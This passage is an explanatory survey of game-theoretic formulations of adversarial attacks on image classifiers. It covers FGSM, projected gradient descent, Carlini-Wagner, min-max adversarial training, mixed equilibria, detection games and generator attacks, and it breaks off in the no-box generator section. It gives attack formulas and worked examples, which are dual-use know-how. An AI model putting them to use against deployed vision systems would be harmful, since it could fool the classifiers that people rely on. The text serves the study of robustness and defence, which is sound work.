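# Game-theoretic formulations of adversarial example generation for image classifiers

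## Adversarial examples and the game terms needed to study them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. Most of the research concerns images, and people often can't see any difference between the original and the altered copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, they made barely visible changes to a set of pictures that the image network AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every one an ostrich.

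Adversarial examples are most worrying when a system acts on the label. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) show a traffic sign that a network classifies as "go right or straight" before a small change and "go left or straight" after it. They admit that such cases are somewhat artificial, since a real car would also use other sensors before turning.

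To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches the images close to the original for one that the network misclassifies. Many attacks search by following the network's gradient, which shows how the output changes with each pixel. Some researchers instead describe the search as a two-player game and solve it with methods from game theory and board-game programs.

### The classifier and the attack

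An image classifier is a function that maps pixel values to one label from a fixed list. A greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels enters as $hw$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a colour image as $3hw$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes the logits $Z(x)$, which are raw scores for each class given an image $x$. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers $F(x)_i$ that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability.

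Take an image $x$ that the classifier $C$ labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ close to $x$ with $C(x') \neq C(x)$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if $C(x') = t$ for a wrong label $t$ chosen in advance. For example, getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign is a targeted attack, and is harder than getting it classified as anything other than a stop sign. Results for targeted attacks depend on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices: a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label to reach for that image, and the hardest.

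### How close is close

Researchers commonly use four numerical measures of how close an altered image is to the original. Suppose an image has four pixels, with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). Copy A, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), changes the second pixel by 0.3 and the third by 0.4. Copy B, (0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.3), changes every pixel by 0.1.

| Distance | How to compute it | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
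| L0 | count the changed values | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | add up the sizes of the changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | square the changes, add them up, take the root | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | take the largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Copy A is nearer under L0 and copy B is nearer under the other three distances, so "the nearest adversarial example" has meaning only for a specified distance. A value under one distance also can't be converted into a value under another. For example, images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8.

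L0 can be counted in two ways for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels changes, while others count each changed channel, so a pixel altered in all three can count as 1 or 3. None of these distances faithfully measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner concede. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, though its L2 distance from the original may be large.

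Many attacks work under a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$: the largest distance from the original that the attacker may use.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients from it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, often a limited number of times. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) adds a no-box attacker, who cannot query the target at all. This attacker knows roughly what type of model the target is, has data similar to its training data, and can train a stand-in model to practise on. A grey-box attack lies between white-box and black-box, using some information drawn from the model but not all of it. For instance, one version of the method by Wu and colleagues measures how sensitive the classification is to each input value and uses the results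 to divide up the image.

Authors don't use these labels uniformly. What Bose and colleagues name no-box often appears elsewhere as a "black-box transfer attack".

A no-box attacker depends on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial copies of MNIST digits for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, then tested them on a separate network with layers of 100 units. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong. Random noise of a greater average size caused it no errors, so general damage to the picture does not explain the mistakes. Transfer varied widely, with error rates from 2% to 87.1% across all their pairs of different models.

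### Two objectives

An attacker can ask for the smallest change that flips the label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $n$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form, using the L2 distance. An untargeted attack instead requires $C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)$. Wu and colleagues call the minimum distance the maximum safe radius, because no adversarial example lies closer. If an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't prove that it is the nearest, the example's distance from $x$ is only an upper bound on this radius.

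The other objective fixes the budget and asks for the largest loss within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. The loss $L$ grows as the model gives the correct label less probability, and is usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln F(x)_y$. A high loss is an imperfect proxy for misclassification. With ten classes, a loss above $\ln 10$ (about 2.3) means that the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more. A loss below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model predicts it. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the rest of the probability is spread over the other classes.

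The smallest-change problem gives a distance for each image, while the largest-loss problem gives a yes-or-no answer for each image at one chosen budget. Solving the largest-loss problem at a series of budgets gives an estimate of the distance.

### Three attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, goes for the largest loss under an L∞ budget, and does it in one step:

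$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Very near $x$, the loss is almost linear in the change, so $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. An L∞ budget lets each pixel change by up to $\epsilon$, so the approximate loss rises most when each pixel moves up by $\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and down by $\epsilon$ where it is negative. Suppose the four-pixel image has gradient (0.5, −2, 0.1, −0.4) and the budget is 0.1. The method then produces copy B, and the predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.3. The third pixel hardly affects the loss but moves as far as the second, because an L∞ budget limits only how far each pixel moves, however many pixels change.

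That sum also grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear functions, so thousands of tiny changes add up in a large image. For logistic regression, a simple classifier built on one weighted sum, their formula gives the exact worst case. For deep networks, the explanation is disputed. Many of these networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more creases along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The attack still works, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a single long step is the best attack.

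Projected gradient descent takes many short steps instead, and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget $\epsilon$. If a step takes the image outside the permitted region, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back. Under an L∞ budget, this means clipping every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The objective is still to maximize the loss within the budget. The fast gradient sign method is the same procedure with a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

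Taking more steps doesn't guarantee finding the true maximum, since the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. To check how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended on peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much higher ones. The runs are decent evidence for this but not proof, since isolated higher peaks may exist, and the conjecture does not cover attacks that search without gradients.

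The Carlini-Wagner attack solves the smallest-change problem. Its difficulty lies in the condition $C(x+\delta)=t$, which is either true or false and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty, and in the L2 version of the attack they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

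The function $f$ measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 5, $f$ is 3, and it falls to 0 when the two are equal. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ falls no further, and the optimiser then works only on shrinking the change to the image. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target's logit to exceed the others by a margin. The constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the size of the change. The attack rarely flips the label if $c$ is too low and changes the image more than necessary if $c$ is too high, so the procedure uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. To keep pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$, and let the optimiser adjust $w$.

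Among the seven choices of $f$ tested, the best gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy. The cross-entropy penalty is nearly flat around a correctly classified image and steep near the adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ works well throughout the optimisation. The attack is slow. In these trials it ran 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 optimisation steps each, while the fast gradient sign method computes a single gradient.

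Minimizing the number of changed pixels is harder still, because a count has no gradient. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contributed least, until few are left to change. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them in order of a score.

### The vocabulary of games

A toy example is enough to introduce the game terms. A designer can deploy network A or network B. An attacker has prepared two changes to one image: P, which fools only A, and Q, which fools only B.

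A player is anyone whose choice affects the result and who prefers some results to others. Here the players are the designer and the attacker.

A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation that can arise. In the toy case, the attacker's rule is "use P" or "use Q", but an attacker who alters one pixel at a time needs a rule that covers every partly altered image.

A payoff is the number a player tries to maximize. Here, the attacker's payoff is 1 if the classifier mislabels the image and −1 if it labels the image correctly.

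A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The toy case is zero-sum if the designer receives −1 whenever the attack works and 1 whenever it fails.

In this field, a cooperative game is one in which the players have the same objective. For example, two programs that run an attack together, one choosing where to alter the image and the other choosing how, are cooperating if both try to minimize the change needed to flip the label.

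A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy. The best response to network A is P. An attacker who runs projected gradient descent on a trained network is trying to compute a best response to that network.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching strategy alone. In the toy case, no pair of one network and one change is an equilibrium, because the designer would respond to P by switching to B, the attacker would respond to B with Q, and the cycle would repeat.

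A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, the attack works half the time and neither player can do better by favouring one option, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice first, and the follower sees that choice before responding. A designer who publishes a network is the leader, and an attacker who downloads it is the follower, who always wins in the toy case.

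Mądry and colleagues write the problem of building a robust classifier in just this order, although their own term for it is a saddle point problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The designer (the leader) picks the parameters $\theta$. Then, for each image, the attacker (the follower) picks the change from the permitted set $S$ that maximizes the loss. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images. The inner maximization is the largest-loss objective, so an attack on a fixed network is the follower's move in this game.

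### Who the players are

Some formulations also treat the classifier as a player. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that training a network on adversarial examples amounts to learning to play against an adversary. Bose and colleagues later described a zero-sum game in which one network generates attacks and another learns to classify them correctly, so the attacker has to account for a classifier that adapts.

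*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes a game in which two players divide the attacker's work. The classifier is fixed, and neither player defends it. The feature player picks a region of the image, then the pixel player picks pixels inside it and makes them lighter or darker. They repeat these turns until the label changes or the budget runs out. The feature player tries to find the nearest adversarial example, while the pixel player may help, obstruct or choose at random. Wu and colleagues later let the feature player be the hostile one instead. In one version of their game, it steers the search towards regions where changing the label requires the largest change to the image.

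The word "opponent" therefore has two meanings in this literature. In a game against the classifier, the opponent is a model or its designer, and an equilibrium describes how well attack and defence perform once each has adjusted to the other. In a game between a feature player and a pixel player, any opponent is part of the search procedure, and the solution is a distance specific to one image and one trained network.

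## The attacker and the classifier as opponents

In the game between an attacker and a classifier, the designer chooses the network's parameters $\theta$. The attacker chooses an attack $a$, which is a rule that turns each labelled image $(x,y)$ into an altered image $a(x,y)$ within the perturbation budget. The payoff is the expected loss:

$$V(\theta, a) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\, a(x,y),\, y)\big]$$

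The attacker tries to raise $V$ and the designer tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, $V$ is the error rate under attack.

### Who commits first

If the designer commits first, the game is the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues pose, and the designer looks for the network with the smallest worst-case loss, $\min_\theta \max_a V$. If the attacker commits first, the designer can train a network to suit the attack, and the best the attacker can secure is $\max_a \min_\theta V$. The player who moves second has more information, so

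$$\max_a \min_\theta V(\theta,a) \ \le\ \min_\theta \max_a V(\theta,a)$$

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) mostly study the case where the designer commits first, because a classifier's parameters are often public. They consider the opposite order unrealistic but useful, since it gives a lower bound on the loss.

A small game with invented numbers shows how much the order can matter. The designer chooses defence X or Y, the attacker chooses attack A or B, and the table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent for each combination.

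| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 80 | 30 |
| Defence Y | 40 | 70 |

A designer who commits first to defence X will face attack B, which leaves accuracy at 30. Committing to Y brings attack A and leaves accuracy at 40, so Y is the better commitment. If the attacker commits first, the designer answers A with X, which leaves accuracy at 80, and B with Y, which leaves it at 70, so the attacker picks B. The designer therefore gets an accuracy of 40 by moving first and 70 by moving second.

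There is no pure equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, because the best responses form a cycle.

Now suppose neither player sees the other's choice, and the designer plays X with probability $p$. Accuracy is $80p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 40p$ against attack A and $30p + 70(1-p) = 70 - 40p$ against attack B. Raising $p$ increases accuracy against A but lowers it against B, so worst-case accuracy is highest where the two are equal, at $p = 0.375$, which gives 55 against either attack. If the attacker plays A with probability $q$, accuracy is $30 + 50q$ for X and $70 - 30q$ for Y, and these are also equal at 55 when $q = 0.5$. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a mixed equilibrium, and 55 is the value of the game.

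The designer could publish the probability 0.375 without losing anything, because both attacks give 55 against that mixture. Only the outcome of each random draw has to stay secret.

### A gradient attack as an approximate best response

If the network is fixed, the attacker's best response is to maximise the loss on each image separately, because the payoff is an average over images and the budget applies to each image on its own. Attackers can rarely do this exactly for a deep network. Hamm and Mehra treat the fast gradient sign method, its multi-step version and the Carlini-Wagner attack as approximations of this maximisation. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step based on a linear approximation of the loss.

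At each step of adversarial training, the designer attacks the current network on a batch of images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Each player responds to the other's latest move, and such responses can cycle, as they do in the two-by-two game.

Hamm and Mehra looked for this behaviour in networks trained on MNIST digits. They attacked a network with the fast gradient sign method, retrained it on an equal mix of clean and altered images, and repeated both steps for 80 rounds. They then tested classifiers from different rounds against attacks from different rounds. The table gives error rates in per cent for a budget of 0.3 on pixel values from −1 to 1, which equals 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the highest error in the whole test, including attacks made for that particular classifier.

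| Classifier | Round 1 attack | Round 2 attack | Round 80 attack | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 98.3 | 56.6 | 8.7 | 98.3 |
| Retrained once | 1.5 | 89.2 | 8.0 | 89.2 |
| Retrained twice | 84.1 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 84.1 |
| Retrained 80 times | 35.2 | 11.7 | 2.1 | 35.2 |

The first retraining cut the error under the first attack from 98.3% to 1.5%, but a new attack on the retrained network raised the error to 89.2%. The second retraining made the network resistant to the new attack but vulnerable to the first one again. Hamm and Mehra conclude that researchers should report results for pairs of attacks and defences, because the strength of each depends on the other.

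They also proposed a training method for a designer who commits first. Such a designer has to allow for the way the attack will change when the parameters change:

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial a}$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. For an attack that takes one gradient step, Hamm and Mehra show that the second term amounts to a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Training then favours networks whose loss changes slowly as the image changes. With this penalty, the highest error in the same test fell to 14.4%. Alternating training without the penalty did slightly better at this budget, at 13.0%, but worse at the three others, so the penalty seems to help a little.

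A bigger problem is that the method prepares the classifier only for the kind of attack used in training. Hamm and Mehra trained a second network to produce changes within the same budget, and these raised the penalised classifier's error to 100%. The classifier had looked robust only because the fast gradient sign method was a poor approximation to the attacker's best response.

### When pure equilibria fail

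A real designer can choose among infinitely many classifiers, and an attacker can alter each image in infinitely many ways. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether this larger game has a pure equilibrium when there are two classes.

Pinot and colleagues first found an equilibrium of little practical interest. In a simple example, two classes form bell curves along a line, and the classifier's border lies where the curves cross. An attacker who faces no penalty for altering images can push every point towards the border. If the curves are symmetric, both shift inwards by the same amount and the best border stays where it was, so neither player can improve. Pinot and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic because it also alters images that the classifier already gets wrong and images that cannot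 reach the border.

Pinot and colleagues added a small penalty for the attacker, based on either the share of images altered or the average size of the changes. Under the first penalty, the best attack moves points across the border if they are close enough and leaves the rest alone. The strip on each side of the border then contains only points from the opposite class. The designer's best response is to swap the labels in the two strips. The old attack then moves points to places where the new classifier labels them correctly, so the attacker has to change again. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists under either penalty.

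The proof rules out a network and an attack that are each the best response to the other, but there may still be a best network to publish. The two-by-two game has no pure equilibrium either, yet Y is the better defence for a designer who has to commit to one.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) object that Pinot and colleagues let only the classifier randomise. In their own version, the designer chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over classifiers, and the attacker may also randomise where to move each image within the budget. Randomising doesn't help an attacker who knows the classifier or the distribution $\mu$, since some single change is always at least as good, but it can help one who has to commit before seeing the classifier.

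Write $Q$ for the distribution of images and labels after the attack. Meunier and colleagues prove that

$$\inf_{\mu} \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big] \ =\ \max_{Q} \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big]$$

The order of moves stops mattering once both players can randomise. The proof of this result requires a loss that is bounded, never negative and upper semicontinuous, which means roughly that its value at a jump is the higher one. In two-class problems, the error rate meets these conditions for neural networks with continuous activation functions. An optimal attack always exists. There may be no optimal mixture of classifiers, but the designer can get as close to the optimal value as desired, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) uses the randomised game because the deterministic one may have no equilibrium.

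### Do randomised classifiers help?

Pinot and colleagues prove that for any single classifier, some mixture, which draws one of several classifiers at random for each prediction, has a better worst case against their penalised attacker. They also built a mixture with one round of boosting, a technique that adds a classifier to make up for the mistakes of an earlier one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under projected gradient descent adapted to it, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the figures were 53% and 35%.

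Those gains are large, but each figure comes from a single attack, so it is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. As the MNIST experiment showed, a stronger attack can completely change the results.

Meunier and colleagues use points on a line to show how choosing randomly between classifiers can reduce error under attack. Half of the points have label −1 and lie at 0, while the rest have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier gives the label +1 only to points left of −½, and the other only to points right of ½. Under attack, either classifier alone misclassifies every point. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss lowers the expected error to three-quarters, because the attacker can move a point at 0 to fool either classifier but not both.

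However, this benefit depends on limiting the designer to those two classifiers. A single classifier that labels every point −1 does better than the mixture, because it gets only half the points wrong whatever the attacker does. For the general game, Meunier and colleagues show that the best mixture is at least as good as the best single classifier, which does not rule out that the two are equally good.

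Mixing can help only if the component classifiers fail on different changes, because an altered image that fools them all will succeed whichever one is drawn. A randomised classifier also protects a system less well when the attacker can try more than once. If each submission brings a new draw and the attack works half the time, an attacker who submits the same image three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

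### A case with a pure equilibrium

In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) found an equilibrium by restricting what each player can do. The classifier is a fixed function $f$ whose sign gives one of two labels. The attacker adds a change $a(x)$ to the image $x$ and the defender adds a shift $v$, both with L2 length at most $\epsilon$. The attacker's payoff is 1 if the label of $x + a(x) + v$ differs from the label of $x$, and −1 otherwise. The defender has to use the same shift, or draw shifts from the same distribution, for every image, because a real defender would see only the altered image.

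The key assumption is that the border between the classes is flat within a distance of $2\epsilon$ from each image. The most damaging direction is then straight towards the border, whatever shift the defender has chosen:

$$a(x) = -\epsilon\ \mathrm{sgn}(f(x))\ \frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

This attack is the fast gradient method, the L2 version of the fast gradient sign method. In this setting it is an exact best response to every defence, so the defender only needs to respond well to this one attack. Let $\phi(v)$ be the share of images that keep their label under the shift $v$ whatever the attacker does. Choosing at random among the shifts with the largest $\phi(v)$ is optimal, and Pal and Vidal describe this as a form of randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input. They note that always using one of the best shifts works equally well, so the equilibrium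 can be pure. If the best shift protects 70% of images, accuracy at equilibrium is 70%.

The cycle that Pinot and colleagues found cannot start in this game, because the defender can only shift the images and cannot make the attacker's best direction a bad one. In their game, the designer can redraw the classifier's decision boundary after seeing the attack.

The result also assumes that the defender knows the full distribution of images. Pal and Vidal therefore estimate the best shift from $n$ sample images and prove that the resulting loss of performance shrinks at a rate of $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. They tested the estimate on all pairs of classes from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

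| Attack | Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Fast gradient method | None | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| Fast gradient method | Best shift | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| Projected gradient descent | None | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| Projected gradient descent | Best shift | 94.0 | 90.3 |

The one-step attack reduced accuracy more than projected gradient descent did, as the theory predicts. But Pal and Vidal measured accuracy on a version of each network with its decision boundary straightened around the images, so the flat-boundary assumption held by construction. The ranking could be different on the original networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found extra creases along the fast-gradient-sign direction, which suggests that the assumption sometimes fails.

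### Games with measured payoffs

With a short list of attacks and defences, researchers can test every pair, record the results in a matrix and solve the game by linear programming. A finite zero-sum game always has a mixed equilibrium, but the solution covers only the attacks and defences on the list.

*Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection: A Game Theory Perspective* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) uses a payoff matrix to study privacy. One player is a social media user who alters photos to stop software from identifying the people in them. The other is a recogniser that processes each photo to try to undo the alteration before identifying the person. Both use the same fixed network, and each knows the other's options but not the other's choice.

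The test set had 4,820 head images of 366 people, taken from photo albums on Flickr. The network identified 87.8% of the unaltered images correctly. The recogniser could shift an image, add noise, blur it, crop it, combine all four methods, or do only the basic resizing and rounding that any image file needs. The user had six versions of a gradient attack, five of which took some form of processing into account when computing the gradient. Only two options for each player matter at equilibrium, and the table shows their recognition rates in per cent.

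| User's attack | Recogniser adds noise | Recogniser blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for blurring | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Prepared for all four methods | 5.2 | 9.5 |

If the user has to choose one attack, the version prepared for blurring is best and keeps the recognition rate at or below 8.6%. Using it 61% of the time and the combined version 39% of the time lowers that limit to 7.3%. The recogniser's equilibrium strategy is to add noise 52% of the time and blur 48% of the time.

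The user also benefits from knowing how the recogniser behaves. A user who knows that the recogniser always blurs can hold the recognition rate to 5.8%. If the recogniser chooses evenly among all six options, the rate falls to 3.4%, because several of those options are weak. A user who doesn't know that the recogniser can add noise will expect at most 5.8% from the blur-resistant attack but may get 8.6%. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a recogniser that retrained its network on altered photos.

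Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked what a defender loses by revealing whether its classifier is a defended one. Theirs is a no-box attacker, who relies on a stand-in model. The defender deploys either an ordinary network or one trained to resist attacks, and the attacker decides which kind to use as the stand-in. All the experiments use images, with nine attacks and 181 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For one gradient attack, VNI-FGSM, the error rates in per cent on ImageNet were:

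| Stand-in model | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

The attacker does better by matching the defender's choice. If neither sees the other's choice, the defender should deploy an undefended network 21.5% of the time, and the error rate at equilibrium is 36.07%. A defender who has to announce one choice picks the defended network and has an error rate of 36.41%, which is 0.34 percentage points higher. Announcing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

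Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the conflict they measured is small and arises because their transparent defender must commit to a single network. The defender would lose nothing by announcing the probabilities and keeping the draw secret, as in the two-by-two game. The choice of stand-in made a much larger difference. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM added 3.4 points to the error of defended networks when the stand-in was undefended, and up to 17.2 points when it was defended. Tests that use only undefended stand-ins can therefore make a defended network look far safer than it is.

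### A detector that doesn't know the attack

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to reject altered images. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, modelled this as a game between an attacker and an investigator who runs two tests. The first adds noise to the image, removes the noise and checks whether the label has changed. It catches weak attacks, which leave the image only just inside the wrong class. The second test looks for unnatural patterns in the pixels and catches strong attacks.

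The attacker chooses how strong to make the attack. The investigator can tolerate a fixed rate of false alarms and decides how much of that rate to allot to the first test. The payoff is the share of adversarial examples that the investigator detects. Zeng and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photos, 3,000 of them for testing, and counted only attacks that produced the target label.

With a false alarm rate of 3%, the game for the Carlini-Wagner attack has no pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker sets the confidence margin $\kappa$ to 10 with probability 0.87 and to 5 with probability 0.13. The investigator allocates none of the false alarm rate to the first test with probability 0.67 and all 3% with probability 0.33. The detection rate is 36%, compared with 85% for an attack that displaces pixels instead of recolouring them.

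So far, the investigator has known which attack method to expect. In a Bayesian game, one player has private information and the other can only assign probabilities to it. Here, the attacker knows which of four methods is in use, while the investigator considers them equally likely. With this uncertainty, detection of the Carlini-Wagner attack falls from 36% to 20%.

Zeng and colleagues' solution method may exaggerate how much the investigator loses by not knowing which attack was used. They average the four payoff matrices, find the investigator's best strategy for the average, and only then let each kind of attacker choose a strength. When averaging, they pair the weakest setting of one attack with the weakest settings of the others, and so on up the scale. The investigator therefore prepares for four attackers who always pick matching strengths, although each can choose separately. A strategy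 that allowed for separate choices could detect more adversarial examples on average across the four attacks, though not necessarily more Carlini-Wagner examples.

### The objection to a zero-sum game

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that adversarial training gives the attacker the wrong objective. The attacker aims to cause classification errors and the classifier aims to avoid them, but classification error has no useful gradient, a difficulty that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also stresses. In practice, designers therefore replace the error with a smooth surrogate, usually cross-entropy, for both players.

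Replacing classification error with cross-entropy makes sense for the designer. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is at least 1 whenever the predicted label is wrong and never below 0, so it is an upper bound on the error. Lowering it therefore limits how large the error can be. An attacker who raises cross-entropy, however, may not cause any errors.

Suppose a network has ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two altered images. In the first, the correct class has probability 0.40 and a wrong class has 0.45, so the network misclassifies the image. The cross-entropy, in natural logarithms, is 0.92. In the second, the correct class has probability 0.28 and each of the nine others has 0.08. The network classifies this image correctly, but the cross-entropy is 1.27. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the second image and fails, although the first would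 have succeeded.

Robey and colleagues prove that using the surrogate removes any guarantee that the trained classifier is robust. In their version of the game, the players have separate objectives. The attacker tries to cause misclassification itself, and the designer minimises a smooth loss on the resulting images. The attacker can still follow a gradient by maximising the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. The Carlini-Wagner penalty and the attack by Oh and colleagues use similar differences. In the ten-class example, this difference is 0.12 for the first image and −1.25 for the second, so the attacker now correctly chooses the first.

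Robey and colleagues report that the resulting attack matches and sometimes beats leading attacks. Classifiers trained with the new objective are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, and they avoid robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training goes on. The objective therefore seems to improve the reliability of training more than the level of robustness reached.

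When the players' objectives are not exact opposites and the designer commits first, several attacks may be equally good for the attacker but do different amounts of harm to the designer. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker will choose the most harmful of these. They also require the altered data to stay similar to the original, because an unrestricted attacker may produce something useless. In one of their examples, a string of random letters evades a spam filter more easily than a reworded scam, but no spammer would gain from sending it.

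The experiments use spam emails and fake Amazon reviews, not images. Classifiers were trained on early messages and tested on messages from later years. The loosest of three similarity limits gave the worst typical performance, which suggests that preparing a classifier for an attacker with too much freedom can weaken it against real attackers.

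## Training an attack generator against a classifier

An attack generator is a network trained to take an image and output a changed copy within the perturbation budget. It takes a long time to train, but it then alters each image in a single pass, whereas projected gradient descent needs many steps per image. Hamm and Mehra defeated their own defence with such a generator. Bose and colleagues made a generator the attacker in a game for the no-box setting, where the attacker cannot query the target.

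### The no-box game

The attacker knows only that the target belongs to a set of classifiers called the hypothesis class, $\mathcal{F}$. This class can be as narrow as one fully known network or as wide as every network in the DenseNet family. The attacker uses a representative classifier $f$ from this class as a stand-in for the target.

The generator $g$ receives an image $x$, its correct label $y$ and a random input $z$, so it can alter the same image in more than one way. Every output has to stay within the L∞ budget. The generator tries to raise the loss and the classifier tries to lower it:

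$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big]$$

Here the attacker commits first, which suits an attacker who never sees the target classifier. On any set of altered images, the target's loss is at least as high as that of the best classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, so the attacker prepares for that classifier.

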